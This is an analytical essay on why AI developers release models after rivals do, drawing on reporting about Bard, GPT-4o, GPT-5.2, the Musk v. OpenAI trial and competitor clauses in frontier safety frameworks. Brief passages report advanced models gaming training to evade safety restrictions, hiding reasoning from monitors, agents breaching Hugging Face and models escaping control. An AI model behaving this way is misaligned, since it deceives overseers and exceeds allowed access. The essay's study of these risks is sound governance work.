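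Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) gives the fullest account of the safety reviews, drawing on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former employees. Screenshots of an internal discussion showed one tester calling Bard "a pathological liar". Another wrote that it regularly gave instructions for landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third wrote that its scuba-diving advice would probably cause serious injury or death. In February, an employee posted a message asking Google not to launch Bard, and nearly 7,000 people viewed it.

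In December, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, met the group responsible for upholding the company's AI principles and suggested that faster releases might require compromises. Google scores products on several measures of readiness. Child safety still required a score of 100%, but Gennai said that for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, 80 or 85% might be enough instead of 99%. In March, according to people familiar with the matter, she overruled a risk evaluation in which members of her team said Bard was not ready because it could cause harm.

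Gennai disputes that the decision was hers alone. She told Bloomberg that she added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business. They approved a "limited experimental launch" with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority. Prakash (2023) reported in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes* that Pichai told employees "things will go wrong" as Bard opened.

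### What had changed at Google

If Google had learned about hazard from ChatGPT, it should have lowered its estimate of the harm Bard could do. Neither newspaper reports that it did. Gennai's advice lowered the score a product needed, not the number of faults reviewers expected, and the slides referred to the risk Google was willing to take. Google's testers and reviewers were still objecting in February and March. In any case, the executives could have learned very little about rare or slow harms from two weeks of ChatGPT.

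An informational cascade could also lead a company to launch a product over its own reviewers' objections. To show that this happened with Bard, a researcher would need evidence that the leaders who approved it took OpenAI's release as a sign that their reviewers were too worried. Bloomberg reports no such reasoning. It reports that some employees thought Bard was safer than competing chatbots, but it does not connect that opinion to the decision.

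The evidence is better that Google learned how much the public would tolerate. Dean's argument in December was about reputation. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders then decided the public might forgive a product's shortcomings if the company called it an "experiment". *An overview of Bard* (Manyika and Hsiao, 2023) did call Bard an experiment, and OpenAI had presented ChatGPT similarly. Pichai gave a similar account in a talk in October 2025. He said that before ChatGPT, Google's chatbot was not yet good enough for people to have "been okay with Google putting out that product" (NDTV, *We were working on chatbot too*), and that when ChatGPT launched, he "knew the window had shifted" (The Hans India, *Sundar Pichai Admits Google Was Ready for ChatGPT but Moved Too Cautiously*).

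Two details in the slides count against this interpretation. Google expected more pressure from regulators and listed copyright, privacy and antitrust as the technology's main risks. It also already had AI Test Kitchen, an experimental app for trying out prototypes that was about to enter its third version, so it did not need to learn from OpenAI that the label "experiment" lowers expectations. ChatGPT may still have shown Google how patient users were. Pichai later said that the public's sudden interest in AI had surprised him (Business Insider, 2024), though that is a lesson about demand.

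A company accepts more risk both when it learns that the public is tolerant and when it faces competitive pressure, so the word "recalibrate" could describe either. In Choi and colleagues' model, if the expected liability fell from 10 to 5 because the public had proved forgiving, the highest risk a follower would accept would rise from 9.1% to 16.7%, with no change in the estimate of harm.

The rest of the record points more clearly to competitive pressure. Google had a search business worth $149 billion, and ChatGPT seemed to offer another way to find information. The code red, the founders' return and the 100-day deadline all followed ChatGPT's launch. If Google had learned only that people forgive a chatbot's mistakes, it would have needed none of these measures and could have acted on that lesson at its own pace.

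The lowered fairness score seems five or ten times as likely if the company was responding to competitive pressure as it would be if the company had learned that the hazard was smaller. A company that had become less worried about harm would expect its products to pass the old standard more easily and would have less reason to change it. The Green Lane should not count as independent evidence, because it came from the same drive to release products faster.

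Pichai also said that in "a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later. If so, rivalry changed Bard's release date and the standard it had to meet, but Google would have released something similar anyway. Pichai was recalling events from nearly three years earlier, and he had an interest in showing that Google had not been far behind.

A press report from early 2023, reposted by Kowatek, describes a similar push at Meta. It cites an employee who said colleagues had circulated memos urging faster approval of AI products to take advantage of the latest technology. The memos show what some staff wanted, but a researcher would need the managers' replies to know whether Meta changed anything.

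### GPT-4o and Google's conference

OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that could converse by voice, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google opened its annual developer conference. Google had announced the conference date about two months earlier, so OpenAI had time to plan around it.

The Washington Post, citing people familiar with the launch, reported in July 2024 that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush a new set of tests to meet a launch date that the company's leaders had chosen. Its sources said that OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the safety team knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The public has not seen the test schedule or the decision that set the date.

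A more specific claim comes from the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. They sued OpenAI in California in August 2025, alleging that Altman brought the launch forward to get ahead of Google's Gemini and that this left about a week for safety tests. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death. The allegation about the date is weak evidence by itself, because the plaintiffs have a reason to describe the launch as reckless and their lawyers could have taken the claim from the Washington Post's reporting. The evidence would be much stronger if the plaintiffs obtained a schedule showing that the launch was originally planned for a later date.

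If the allegation is true, GPT-4o shows competitive pressure without a follow-on release. OpenAI would have been responding to a launch that had not happened yet, so it could not have been reassured by how Google's new products performed. News that Google planned a similar launch could have reassured it, but no such news appears in the accounts. If OpenAI had instead chosen the date months earlier for publicity, the conference would still explain the choice of day, but not any loss of testing time.

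### The "code red" memo and GPT-5.2

OpenAI declared its own code red three years after Google's. News organisations reported that Altman told staff in a memo at the start of December 2025 to focus on improving ChatGPT, and that OpenAI would postpone work on advertising and on shopping and health assistants. Qi describes the memo as a response to Gemini overtaking ChatGPT on important benchmarks. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

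The memo is strong evidence that OpenAI felt threatened, but weaker evidence that this affected GPT-5.2's release date. Altman might have written the same memo if the company had set that date in October and never changed it. An order to improve ChatGPT would also cover much besides launching a model. Competition also delayed some products, since OpenAI postponed advertising and shopping.

Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the extra resources had helped with GPT-5.2 but were not the reason it came out that week. Storyboard18 reported that insiders described a push to speed up its development. Both accounts could be accurate if the model was nearly ready and the push saved only a few days. The launch date planned before Gemini 3 appeared in November would show how many days the push saved.

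The reported memo does not discuss whether GPT-5.2 was dangerous. This does not show that OpenAI ignored risk, because a chief executive is unlikely to put a risk estimate in a message to the whole company. Such an estimate would be in the papers that the safety team gave to whoever approved the launch.

### Testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competing AI company, sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable purpose. Former executives and directors testified at the trial in the spring of 2026, and two of them described how OpenAI had handled releases.

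Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified by video that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Shivon Zilis, a former director, said OpenAI's board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication" (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*).

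Neither statement gives a reason for a launch date. Murati's answer concerns what Altman told her, and does not establish that the model skipped its review or that a rival had anything to do with it. Zilis described a failure to inform the board, which might have approved ChatGPT if asked. Both witnesses also had interests of their own. Murati now runs a competing company, while Zilis works for another of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. OpenAI argued that Musk had supported a for-profit arm and was suing to bring down a competitor.

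The testimony is more relevant to what other developers could have inferred from OpenAI's releases. If Zilis is right, a developer that assumed OpenAI's directors had weighed the risks of ChatGPT would have been mistaken. If OpenAI's managers could bypass its safety board, outsiders could learn less about its test results from its launches than they probably supposed. Google's executives would have had to treat ChatGPT's release as weaker evidence because of that possibility, and they could not have known how much weaker.

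The legal issues limited what other evidence about releases came out. Delouya, Gold and Maruf (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week* that Musk's lawyer told the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, that "we could all die" because of AI. She refused to allow such statements in front of the jury, noting that the trial was not about whether AI had damaged humanity. The dispute was about a charity's purpose, so neither side had much reason to reconstruct the schedule of any one model. The jury rejected Musk's claims in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the verdict does not establish whether Murati or Zilis was right about the releases.

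### Staff doubts about unreleased models

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most capable internal models could be released safely. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the debates also covered whether to keep future models for internal use only and whether to train new ones at all. Employees worried that models trained by trial and error were learning to get around safety restrictions to earn higher scores. They also said the most advanced systems sometimes hid their reasoning or gave monitors a misleading account of it.

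OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage. It also cited a recent model whose training it had delayed for more security work. Some employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* notes that the report neither names these employees nor includes any response from executives to that concern.

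This evidence is unusual because it concerns beliefs about hazard and predates any release of the models in question. If Anthropic put one of these models on sale and OpenAI followed within days, a researcher would already know that some of OpenAI's staff had thought the risk too high. The researcher would then need to find out whether Anthropic's launch had changed their minds. If it had reassured the people who approved the release, OpenAI might have set its own evidence aside. If everyone at OpenAI was as worried as before, competitive pressure or marginal-risk reasoning would be more likely explanations.

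Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* also reports that mathematicians have already used unreleased models from both companies to produce proofs. Some capable systems therefore exist well before anyone can buy them, although they may still need months of safety work.

The number of sources is weak evidence of how widespread the doubts are. In a workforce of 5,000, two dozen critics could come forward whether 1% of employees were worried or 50% were, and worried employees have more reason to call a reporter. The people who decide on releases may also disagree with their staff. IBTimes UK quotes the commentator Andrew Curran, who wrote that attitudes among people he knew at AI companies had begun to change in June and attributed the change to what they saw in internal tests. If his impression is correct, these employees were learning about hazard from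 their own companies' models rather than from a competitor's release.

### Why the record favours competition

Leaks and lawsuits expose conflict more readily than agreement. An employee whose warning was ignored may contact a reporter, but a team that examined a rival's record, found it reassuring and approved its own model has no complaint to make. Trials add to this skew because each side looks for material that embarrasses the other. Mint's *The messy courtroom drama over AI’s biggest breakup* lists side deals, short tempers and personal vendettas among the things exposed in Musk's case.

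Companies also write down decisions more often than the beliefs behind them. A launch plan needs a date, an owner and a list of tasks, but staff can carry it out without knowing how dangerous the chief executive thinks the model is. Competitive pressure therefore leaves traces in routine documents, such as a changed launch date, while learning about hazard may leave none.

Staff who expect their messages to be read in court will write fewer of them, and companies do not always keep the messages staff do write. In March 2023, the month Google opened Bard to the public, a federal judge in the antitrust case between Epic Games and Google found that Google had failed to preserve employees' chats. Legal privilege also limits the record, because forecasts of how regulators will react often come from a company's lawyers, and courts generally let companies withhold confidential legal advice. Learning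 about regulators' tolerance could therefore be common but rarely appear in court exhibits.

### Legal routes to better records

Discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents, can produce entire files instead of the pages that a leaker chose. What counts as relevant depends on the claim. In a case like the Raines', where the plaintiffs allege that a hurried launch caused harm, they can ask for draft schedules and test results. Discovery also leads to questions under oath. In 2023, Musk signed a public letter calling for a pause in developing the most powerful models. At trial, OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether he had disclosed at the time that he was starting his own AI company. But parties often exchange documents under secrecy orders, and many cases settle before the public sees any of them.

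Government investigators can seek evidence even if no customer has been injured. The U.S. Federal Trade Commission can order companies to answer questions and provide documents for a study, even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas. After the Axios report, Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees who were raising the alarm. Testimony from staff who approved releases, including those who had no complaint, would correct some of the bias in leaks.

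The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, cover staff who assess the most serious risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. They might not cover an employee who only thought a launch was too hasty, or who saw managers reassured by a rival's release.

Mandatory reports would be the most systematic source because they cover uneventful launches as well as contested ones. SB 53 requires developers to publish certain information about new frontier models, but Qi observes that it does not require them to test a model's quality. In the European Union, companies that have signed the code of practice for the most capable models agree to give regulators a report on each model's risks and why they consider those risks acceptable. Neither set of rules requires a developer to record when it chose a launch date or whether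 a rival's release changed its assessment. If developers had to record both and date every revision, a regulator could compare a developer's beliefs before and after a rival's launch.

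## What developers say about rivals when they explain a release

Developers also explain their releases in public, through launch posts, interviews and policies. Unlike leaks and lawsuits, these statements cover uneventful launches. But developers choose which reasons to give, and they address customers, regulators and perhaps a future jury.

### Five kinds of public reason

| Stated reason | What it would support, if true and decisive | Example |
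|---|---|---|
| Our own tests and safeguards were good enough | Shared readiness, though developers say this whatever the cause | OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| A rival's release showed that the harm was acceptable | Learning about hazard | No known example |
| Comparable models are already available | Marginal-risk reasoning | OpenAI on its open-weight models, August 2025 |
| We would fall behind | Competitive pressure | Anthropic on its safety policy, February 2026 |
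| The public is ready | Learning about tolerance | Sundar Pichai on Google's chatbot, October 2025 |

Developers cite their own tests at almost every launch. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model with Critical cybersecurity capability, the highest level in its safety framework, and based the case for release on OpenAI's own evaluations and stronger safeguards. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* similarly described sandboxes, alignment tests and monitoring. A developer would publish such posts whether it had learned from a rival, feared one or ignored them all, so the posts are little evidence for any one of these explanations over the others.

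An admission that the company would fall behind is more informative because it is embarrassing. Suppose, with invented rates, that developers under competitive pressure publicly make this admission 10% of the time and other developers make it 1% of the time. An admission then multiplies the odds of competitive pressure by ten, while silence lowers them by only 9%.

In the examples of the last two reasons, neither developer was explaining a launch at the time it happened. Anthropic was explaining a change of policy, and Pichai's remark that the "window had shifted" after ChatGPT came more than two years after Google opened Bard to the public.

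No developer appears to have said publicly that a rival's release lowered its own estimate of the harm its model could do. Even if this happens, developers have good reasons to keep quiet about it. A developer that said so would be crediting a competitor and conceding that its own tests had left doubts, and if the model later hurt someone, a plaintiff would quote the statement. Suppose that such learning had decided ten releases. The chance of no admission at all would be 35% if developers admitted it one time in ten, and 0.1% if they admitted it half the time.

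The true rate is probably nearer the low end, so developers' silence about rivals is weak evidence against learning. It is still some evidence, because developers mention rivals when the comparison helps them, as they do in their safety frameworks.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, says the company increasingly made important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". A developer in that position has little reason to conclude from a rival's launch that the risk is acceptable. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote the post, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They were arguing for shared industry standards, so they had a reason to stress how little developers know about one another.

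### Reasons stated in advance

A safety framework sets out the grounds for a release before the developer knows what its rivals will launch, so the developer cannot tailor those grounds to a particular launch. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief for GovAI, examined the frameworks that thirteen organisations had published by October 2025. At least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

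| Framework | The comparison | What the comparison can change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | An actor that has passed a danger threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | The safeguards Anthropic requires |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A developer with a High or Critical model and no comparable safeguards | The safeguards OpenAI requires in that area |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models with similar capabilities and weaker security | The recommended level of security |
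| Meta, February 2025 | Whether a catastrophe would happen without this particular model | Whether the model counts as critical |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Available tools, including open-weight models | Whether the model has a dangerous capability, and at what level |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, which may include other models | Whether the model reaches a threshold |

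Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would consider weaker protection for a model they already regarded as dangerous. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon compare their model with others earlier, when they decide whether it is dangerous enough to need special treatment. Outsiders would find this harder to notice, because the company would not be making an exception to its rules. Under Meta's definition, a model is critical only if the harmful scenario would not occur without it. If two companies had equivalent models on the market, each could point to the other's, and neither model would count as critical.

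A reader could easily mistake Google's marginal-risk reasoning for learning. Its framework allows security levels to change "if our understanding of the risks changes". Google gives the example of a model no more capable than public models with weaker security, and says stronger security would then bring little benefit. In that case, Google would have learned what else was available, but not that its own model was less dangerous.

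Most of this language leaves the companies a lot of freedom. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and often leave unclear who makes the final decision. It also warned that measuring risk relative to competitors could let the whole industry weaken its standards.

### OpenAI's conditions and Anthropic's

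The clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, added in April 2025, applies when another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability in an area such as cybersecurity without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, if it meets these conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that the situation has occurred.
- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
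- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The article fairly describes what the clause could lead to, but omits its conditions. It also conflates capability with risk, since a model with Critical capability might pose an acceptable risk if its safeguards were strong enough.

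Another passage in the framework has attracted less attention but may matter more. When OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it must consider, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' deployments. This applies to ordinary decisions as well as exceptional ones. The passage does not require OpenAI to announce that a rival's model influenced the judgement, or to stay more protective than that rival. A comparison with competitors could therefore affect a release without OpenAI invoking the clause.

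Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. A broader clause, which Williams and colleagues trace to October 2024, remained in the May 2025 version. It says Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another actor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent measures, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall level of risk, including the risk from its own systems, and press the US government to regulate.

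Anthropic's clause could take effect sooner than OpenAI's, because OpenAI has to confirm that something has happened, whereas Anthropic could act on a forecast that a rival would soon pass a threshold. In principle, Anthropic could launch first in response to an unreleased model, and a list of launch dates would show the rival as the follower. Anthropic also did not promise to remain more protective than the rival.

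### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a potentially dangerous model if a competitor had already released a similar one, and that pauses would no longer apply if Anthropic believed it did not lead its competitors.

The first of these tests depends on whether the danger already exists elsewhere, which is marginal-risk reasoning, and the second depends on Anthropic's position in the race. If Anthropic and a rival had equally advanced models and neither had released one, the first test would still require a pause, because no similar model would be on the market, but the second would not.

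Anthropic justified the policy by saying that the political climate had moved towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety had made little headway with the federal government. According to City AM, the company also admitted that it risked falling behind rivals if it kept rigidly to its earlier approach. This is good evidence that competitive pressure shaped the policy, since Anthropic had built its reputation on caution and had much to lose by admitting it. It is weaker evidence about any particular launch, because a company can allow itself to keep pace with rivals and then not need to use that permission.

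Nothing in the reported rationale suggests that Anthropic had come to consider advanced models less dangerous. The company also described its new position inconsistently over the year. In November 2026, as staff doubts about unreleased models became public, it told Axios that it might hold a model back even if that put it at a competitive disadvantage.

A common shock could also explain the policy change. In the same week, the US defence secretary was threatening to cancel Anthropic's contracts in a dispute over military use of its models. City AM reports the dispute alongside the policy change but gives no evidence that one caused the other.

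### The rules OpenAI now applies

OpenAI's competitor clause of April 2025 appears to still be in force. In May 2026, the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its obligations under California law and the European code of practice. The new framework's rules on accepting risk make no exception for a rival's behaviour. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI will not deploy the model until it has added further protection. But the Preparedness Framework, which contains the competitor clause, continues to apply alongside it.

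For biological and chemical weapons, the newer document also measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, a baseline that rivals' releases cannot change. A dangerous model that a competitor releases in 2026 therefore does not make OpenAI's next model look safer. The document says that risk assessments may draw on "insights from other deployed models". If those insights include the fact that a rival's model was deployed for months without incident, the document would allow OpenAI to learn about hazards from rivals' releases. However, OpenAI does not say whose models it means or what it has learned from them.

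On 18 August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, OpenAI says only that it will "evolve" the framework. It gives two reasons: its own agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and there were early signs that Astra had Critical cyber capability. The post does not cite any rival's model.

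Two weeks later, OpenAI assessed Astra under its existing Preparedness Framework and linked to the April 2025 announcement. The April 2025 version said OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its newer training practices. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists no revised Preparedness Framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

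### The companies' case for the clauses

Anthropic argued in 2025 that if another actor had already created a danger, its own contribution would be small. OpenAI argued that a reckless competitor limits how much its own safeguards can achieve. Google argued more generally that some protections benefit society much less unless the whole industry adopts them.

The argument has some force. If anyone can download a model that explains how to break into a computer system, strict refusals from another model may inconvenience security researchers without stopping attackers. Williams and colleagues accept that cutting back safeguards can seem reasonable in such a case.

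But companies in other industries seldom make the comparison this way. Williams and colleagues doubt that a regulator would let an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor's planes had killed more people. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Under the competitor clauses, by contrast, the least careful company can lower the standard for everyone else. The brief finds a closer parallel in biosecurity, where one more laboratory working on a virus that many already study may add little risk, but those laboratories work under strict oversight.

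None of the frameworks in the brief gave the cost of safeguards as a reason for the clause, though that cost can be large. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing capacity as the models it monitored. A company that dropped a measure like that would save money and could serve more customers, whatever it believed about risk.

### What a developer would have to verify

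Williams and colleagues identify three judgements a company must make to use such a clause, and find that the frameworks do not explain how to make any of them.

The developer has to show that the rival's model has crossed a danger threshold. Companies struggle to do this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections without having determined whether the model needed them. A company assessing a competitor's model may have to rely on published results that are incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests. Joint testing can help, and OpenAI and Anthropic have evaluated each other's models.

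Developers can see only some of a rival's safeguards, because companies keep some secret and questioning a model does not reveal measures that take effect elsewhere, such as checks on who may use it. Two companies may also get equally good protection from different methods. Developers appear to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, so they probably cannot measure a rival's.

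OpenAI's statement of November 2026 suggests that it does not know whether other developers apply comparable standards. If so, it cannot rigorously confirm that they fall short, as its clause requires, and could not properly use the clause against most rivals. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, would be an exception, because outsiders can test them thoroughly and attackers can often remove their protections.

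**The effect on total risk.** The developer also has to show that weaker safeguards of its own would not add meaningfully to the harm. For deliberate misuse, this depends on what attackers know and do:

- They would have to know that the rival's dangerous model exists. If they do not, they may try the better-known company's model instead.
- They would have to be able to switch to it easily. An open model can be hard to run.
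- They would have to gain nothing from using both. Two models with different strengths may be more useful together than either is alone.

The number of accidents depends on how many people use a model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival's poorly protected model has 10 million users and seriously harms 10 of them each year, or one per million. A larger company's model has better safeguards and 100 million users, and it seriously harms 20 of them each year. If the larger company relaxed its safeguards until the rate was 0.9 per million, just below the rival's, its model would harm 90 people. The total would rise from 30 to 100, even though the company had kept its promise to be more protective than the rival. OpenAI's condition on overall risk would rule this out only if the company estimated the effect correctly.

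The risk that a model escapes human control adds up in a similar way. Williams and colleagues give the example of two models, each with a 1% chance of escaping, which together carry roughly twice the risk of one. If more than one escaped, they might also make each other more dangerous.

A developer's mistakes about its rivals are likely to favour relaxing its own safeguards, because it needs only one rival to justify doing so and has a commercial reason to look for one. Suppose it checks four rivals and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that any given one is dangerous and poorly protected. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false justification is 34%.

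Correct judgements could also add up to a bad result. If ten decisions each raised the total risk by 4%, each company could call its contribution small, but the total would rise by 48%. Williams and colleagues compare this to a frog that doesn't notice the water heating. Measuring risk against a fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021, would show the whole increase.

### Why a clause fits three explanations

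A developer that uses such a clause is responding to a rival, as it would under informational learning. It need not believe its model is safe, which is typical of marginal-risk reasoning. Weaker safeguards also save time and money, which matters most when a competitor is taking customers. An observer who saw only a rival's launch followed by a release with fewer safeguards could argue for informational learning, marginal-risk reasoning or competitive pressure.

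The clause is nevertheless close to the opposite of learning about hazard. A developer that learns from a rival relaxes its safeguards because the rival's release went well or because the rival seems to have tested carefully. The clause allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards because a rival has been careless, even though OpenAI says such a rival could significantly increase the baseline risk of severe harm.

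This suggests how to tell the two apart. If developers relaxed after a cautious rival's model had been used without trouble, the clause would not explain it, because a cautious rival gives no ground for invoking the clause. If they relaxed after a rival released a model with few safeguards and people visibly misused it, learning about hazard would not explain it. The least informative case is a rival with weak safeguards whose model has caused no trouble, because that would both reassure a developer and satisfy the clause.

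Marginal-risk reasoning is harder to separate from competitive pressure, but the scope of the change would help distinguish them. A developer that took the clause seriously would relax its safeguards only in the area where the rival was weak. If a rival's model lacked protection against cyberattacks, the developer would have no reason to drop its biological safeguards or cut two weeks of general testing. A developer under competitive pressure would cut whatever most reduced its sales or took the most time.

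The text of such a clause shows only which reasons the developer was prepared to accept. Evidence that any developer has acted on one would have to come from what it did to its safeguards.

### OpenAI's open-weight release

OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, on 5 August 2025 (Goldman, 2025). A developer can't monitor the use of a model or withdraw it once people have downloaded its parameters, so the case for release depended on what malicious users could do with the model.

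In its model card for the release, OpenAI described retraining the larger model to test whether an attacker could bring it to High capability in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. OpenAI concluded that the retrained model still fell short. It also considered whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and concluded that it would not, because on most tests at least one existing open model came close to the retrained version.

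The second answer is marginal-risk reasoning, and it is sounder than most because OpenAI could run the rival models itself. OpenAI compared what the models could do and did not argue that earlier open models had proved harmless in use, so its answer is not an example of learning about hazard.

The competitor clause did not apply, because it concerns safeguards for models with High or Critical capability and OpenAI had found that gpt-oss did not reach High. Under OpenAI's framework, that finding was enough to permit the release without any comparison. The comparison may have reassured OpenAI about a release it could not reverse, or it may have served mainly to answer critics. To tell which, a researcher would need to know whether OpenAI would have cancelled the release if the answer to the second question had been yes.

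OpenAI gave other reasons in a policy statement from the same time, *Open weights and AI for all*. It argued that open models would serve governments whose data cannot leave the country, spoke of building AI on "democratic rails", and quoted a supporter who wanted others to build on "American rails". This is an argument for winning users before foreign models do, which suggests competition, though between countries as much as between companies.

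OpenAI therefore gave at least three public reasons for one release: its own tests, the existence of comparable models, and a contest over whose technology the world would use. A researcher who recorded only the most prominent reason in each document would record one from the model card and a different one from the policy statement.

### What the European code allows

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats security, meaning the protection of a model from theft, differently from safety. Williams and colleagues read the code's sixth commitment as allowing a company to compare its security risks with those of open models. The code exempts a model from that commitment if it is less capable than a model whose parameters are already free to download. The logic is sound in this narrow case, since a thief would gain little by stealing a model worse than one anyone can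 download.

For safety measures such as refusals and monitoring, Williams and colleagues found it less clear whether a company could justify weaker protection by pointing to a competitor.

The code lets a company use another model as a safety reference if it has good grounds to consider that model's risks acceptable and knows enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards to make the comparison. If the new model is no more capable than the reference model and raises no new dangers, the company can skip some steps, including evaluation by independent outsiders. A developer would normally know enough about its own earlier models and might know enough about a rival's open model, but it would seldom know enough about a rival's closed one.

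This provision comes closer to informational learning than any of the competitor clauses, because it lets a company use an earlier model's acceptable risk as evidence about a later one. It could also produce something like a cascade. If one company relied on an open model, and a second relied on the first company's model, the second company's case would rest on an assessment two steps away. The requirement that companies know the reference model in detail limits this danger, and would limit it more if regulators checked how each company had met it.

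### Testing what developers say

One weakness of self-reports is that the people giving the reasons know how each one will sound. They can also be wrong about their own reasons. A manager who wanted to launch for commercial reasons may give a rival's good record too much weight, and honestly report that the record was decisive.

A researcher could still learn something by studying many statements together. Similar work already exists for safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from a research organisation that evaluates AI models, records which elements each company's policy contains. A corpus on releases would need an entry for each explanation a developer gave, with its date, speaker, audience, model and type of reason. It should also record whether the speaker mentioned a rival's good record or its weak safeguards, since these support different explanations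 of the release. The corpus would also need entries for delayed and withheld models.

At least two people should classify each statement independently. Their raw agreement rate would overstate their reliability because it includes agreement by chance. If each person puts 80% of the statements under "own tests passed" and 5% under each of the other four classes, chance alone would produce 65% agreement. An agreement rate of 85% would then be only 57% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, and most of the disagreements could be about the rare statements that matter.

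The entries would not all be independent. Of the six policies with competitor comparisons in the GovAI table, four either date from February 2025 or directly replaced versions that did. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies had promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. That shared deadline explains the timing, and the companies may also have copied one another's wording.

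The researcher would then need to check the corpus against facts that the speakers did not control. A claim that comparable models already existed should appear only when outside tests had found one. If developers made the claim just as often when their model was clearly ahead, it would be a stock phrase. The researcher could also compare how a company explained the same launch to different audiences. If it told regulators about its tests and investors about its rivals, both statements might be true, but the researcher would know that neither was complete.

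The hardest test would be whether a developer's stated reasons help predict its later releases. A researcher would use earlier releases to estimate how each stated reason relates to what the developer does next, then forecast the timing and safeguards of later ones. The researcher would compare these forecasts with others based only on the developer's past schedule, its customers and its rivals' launches. If the stated reasons did not improve the forecasts, they would be of little use for explaining releases. Even if they did, the company might be following its stated policy for reasons it had not disclosed.

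## What followers did to their safeguards

Each explanation for a follow-on release is compatible with almost any launch date, but the explanations predict different safeguards. Suppose a rival opens its model's cybersecurity features to every customer and sees little misuse in six months. A follower that has learned from this would loosen its limits on cybersecurity work but keep its biological safeguards, because the low misuse isn't evidence about biological risks. A follower that fears losing customers would cut whatever delays the launch or annoys buyers, in any area. A follower that was simply ready to launch would keep the safeguards it had planned. If the rival had instead restricted its model because tests showed it to be dangerous, a follower that learned from this would adopt similar restrictions, even if it lost some sales.

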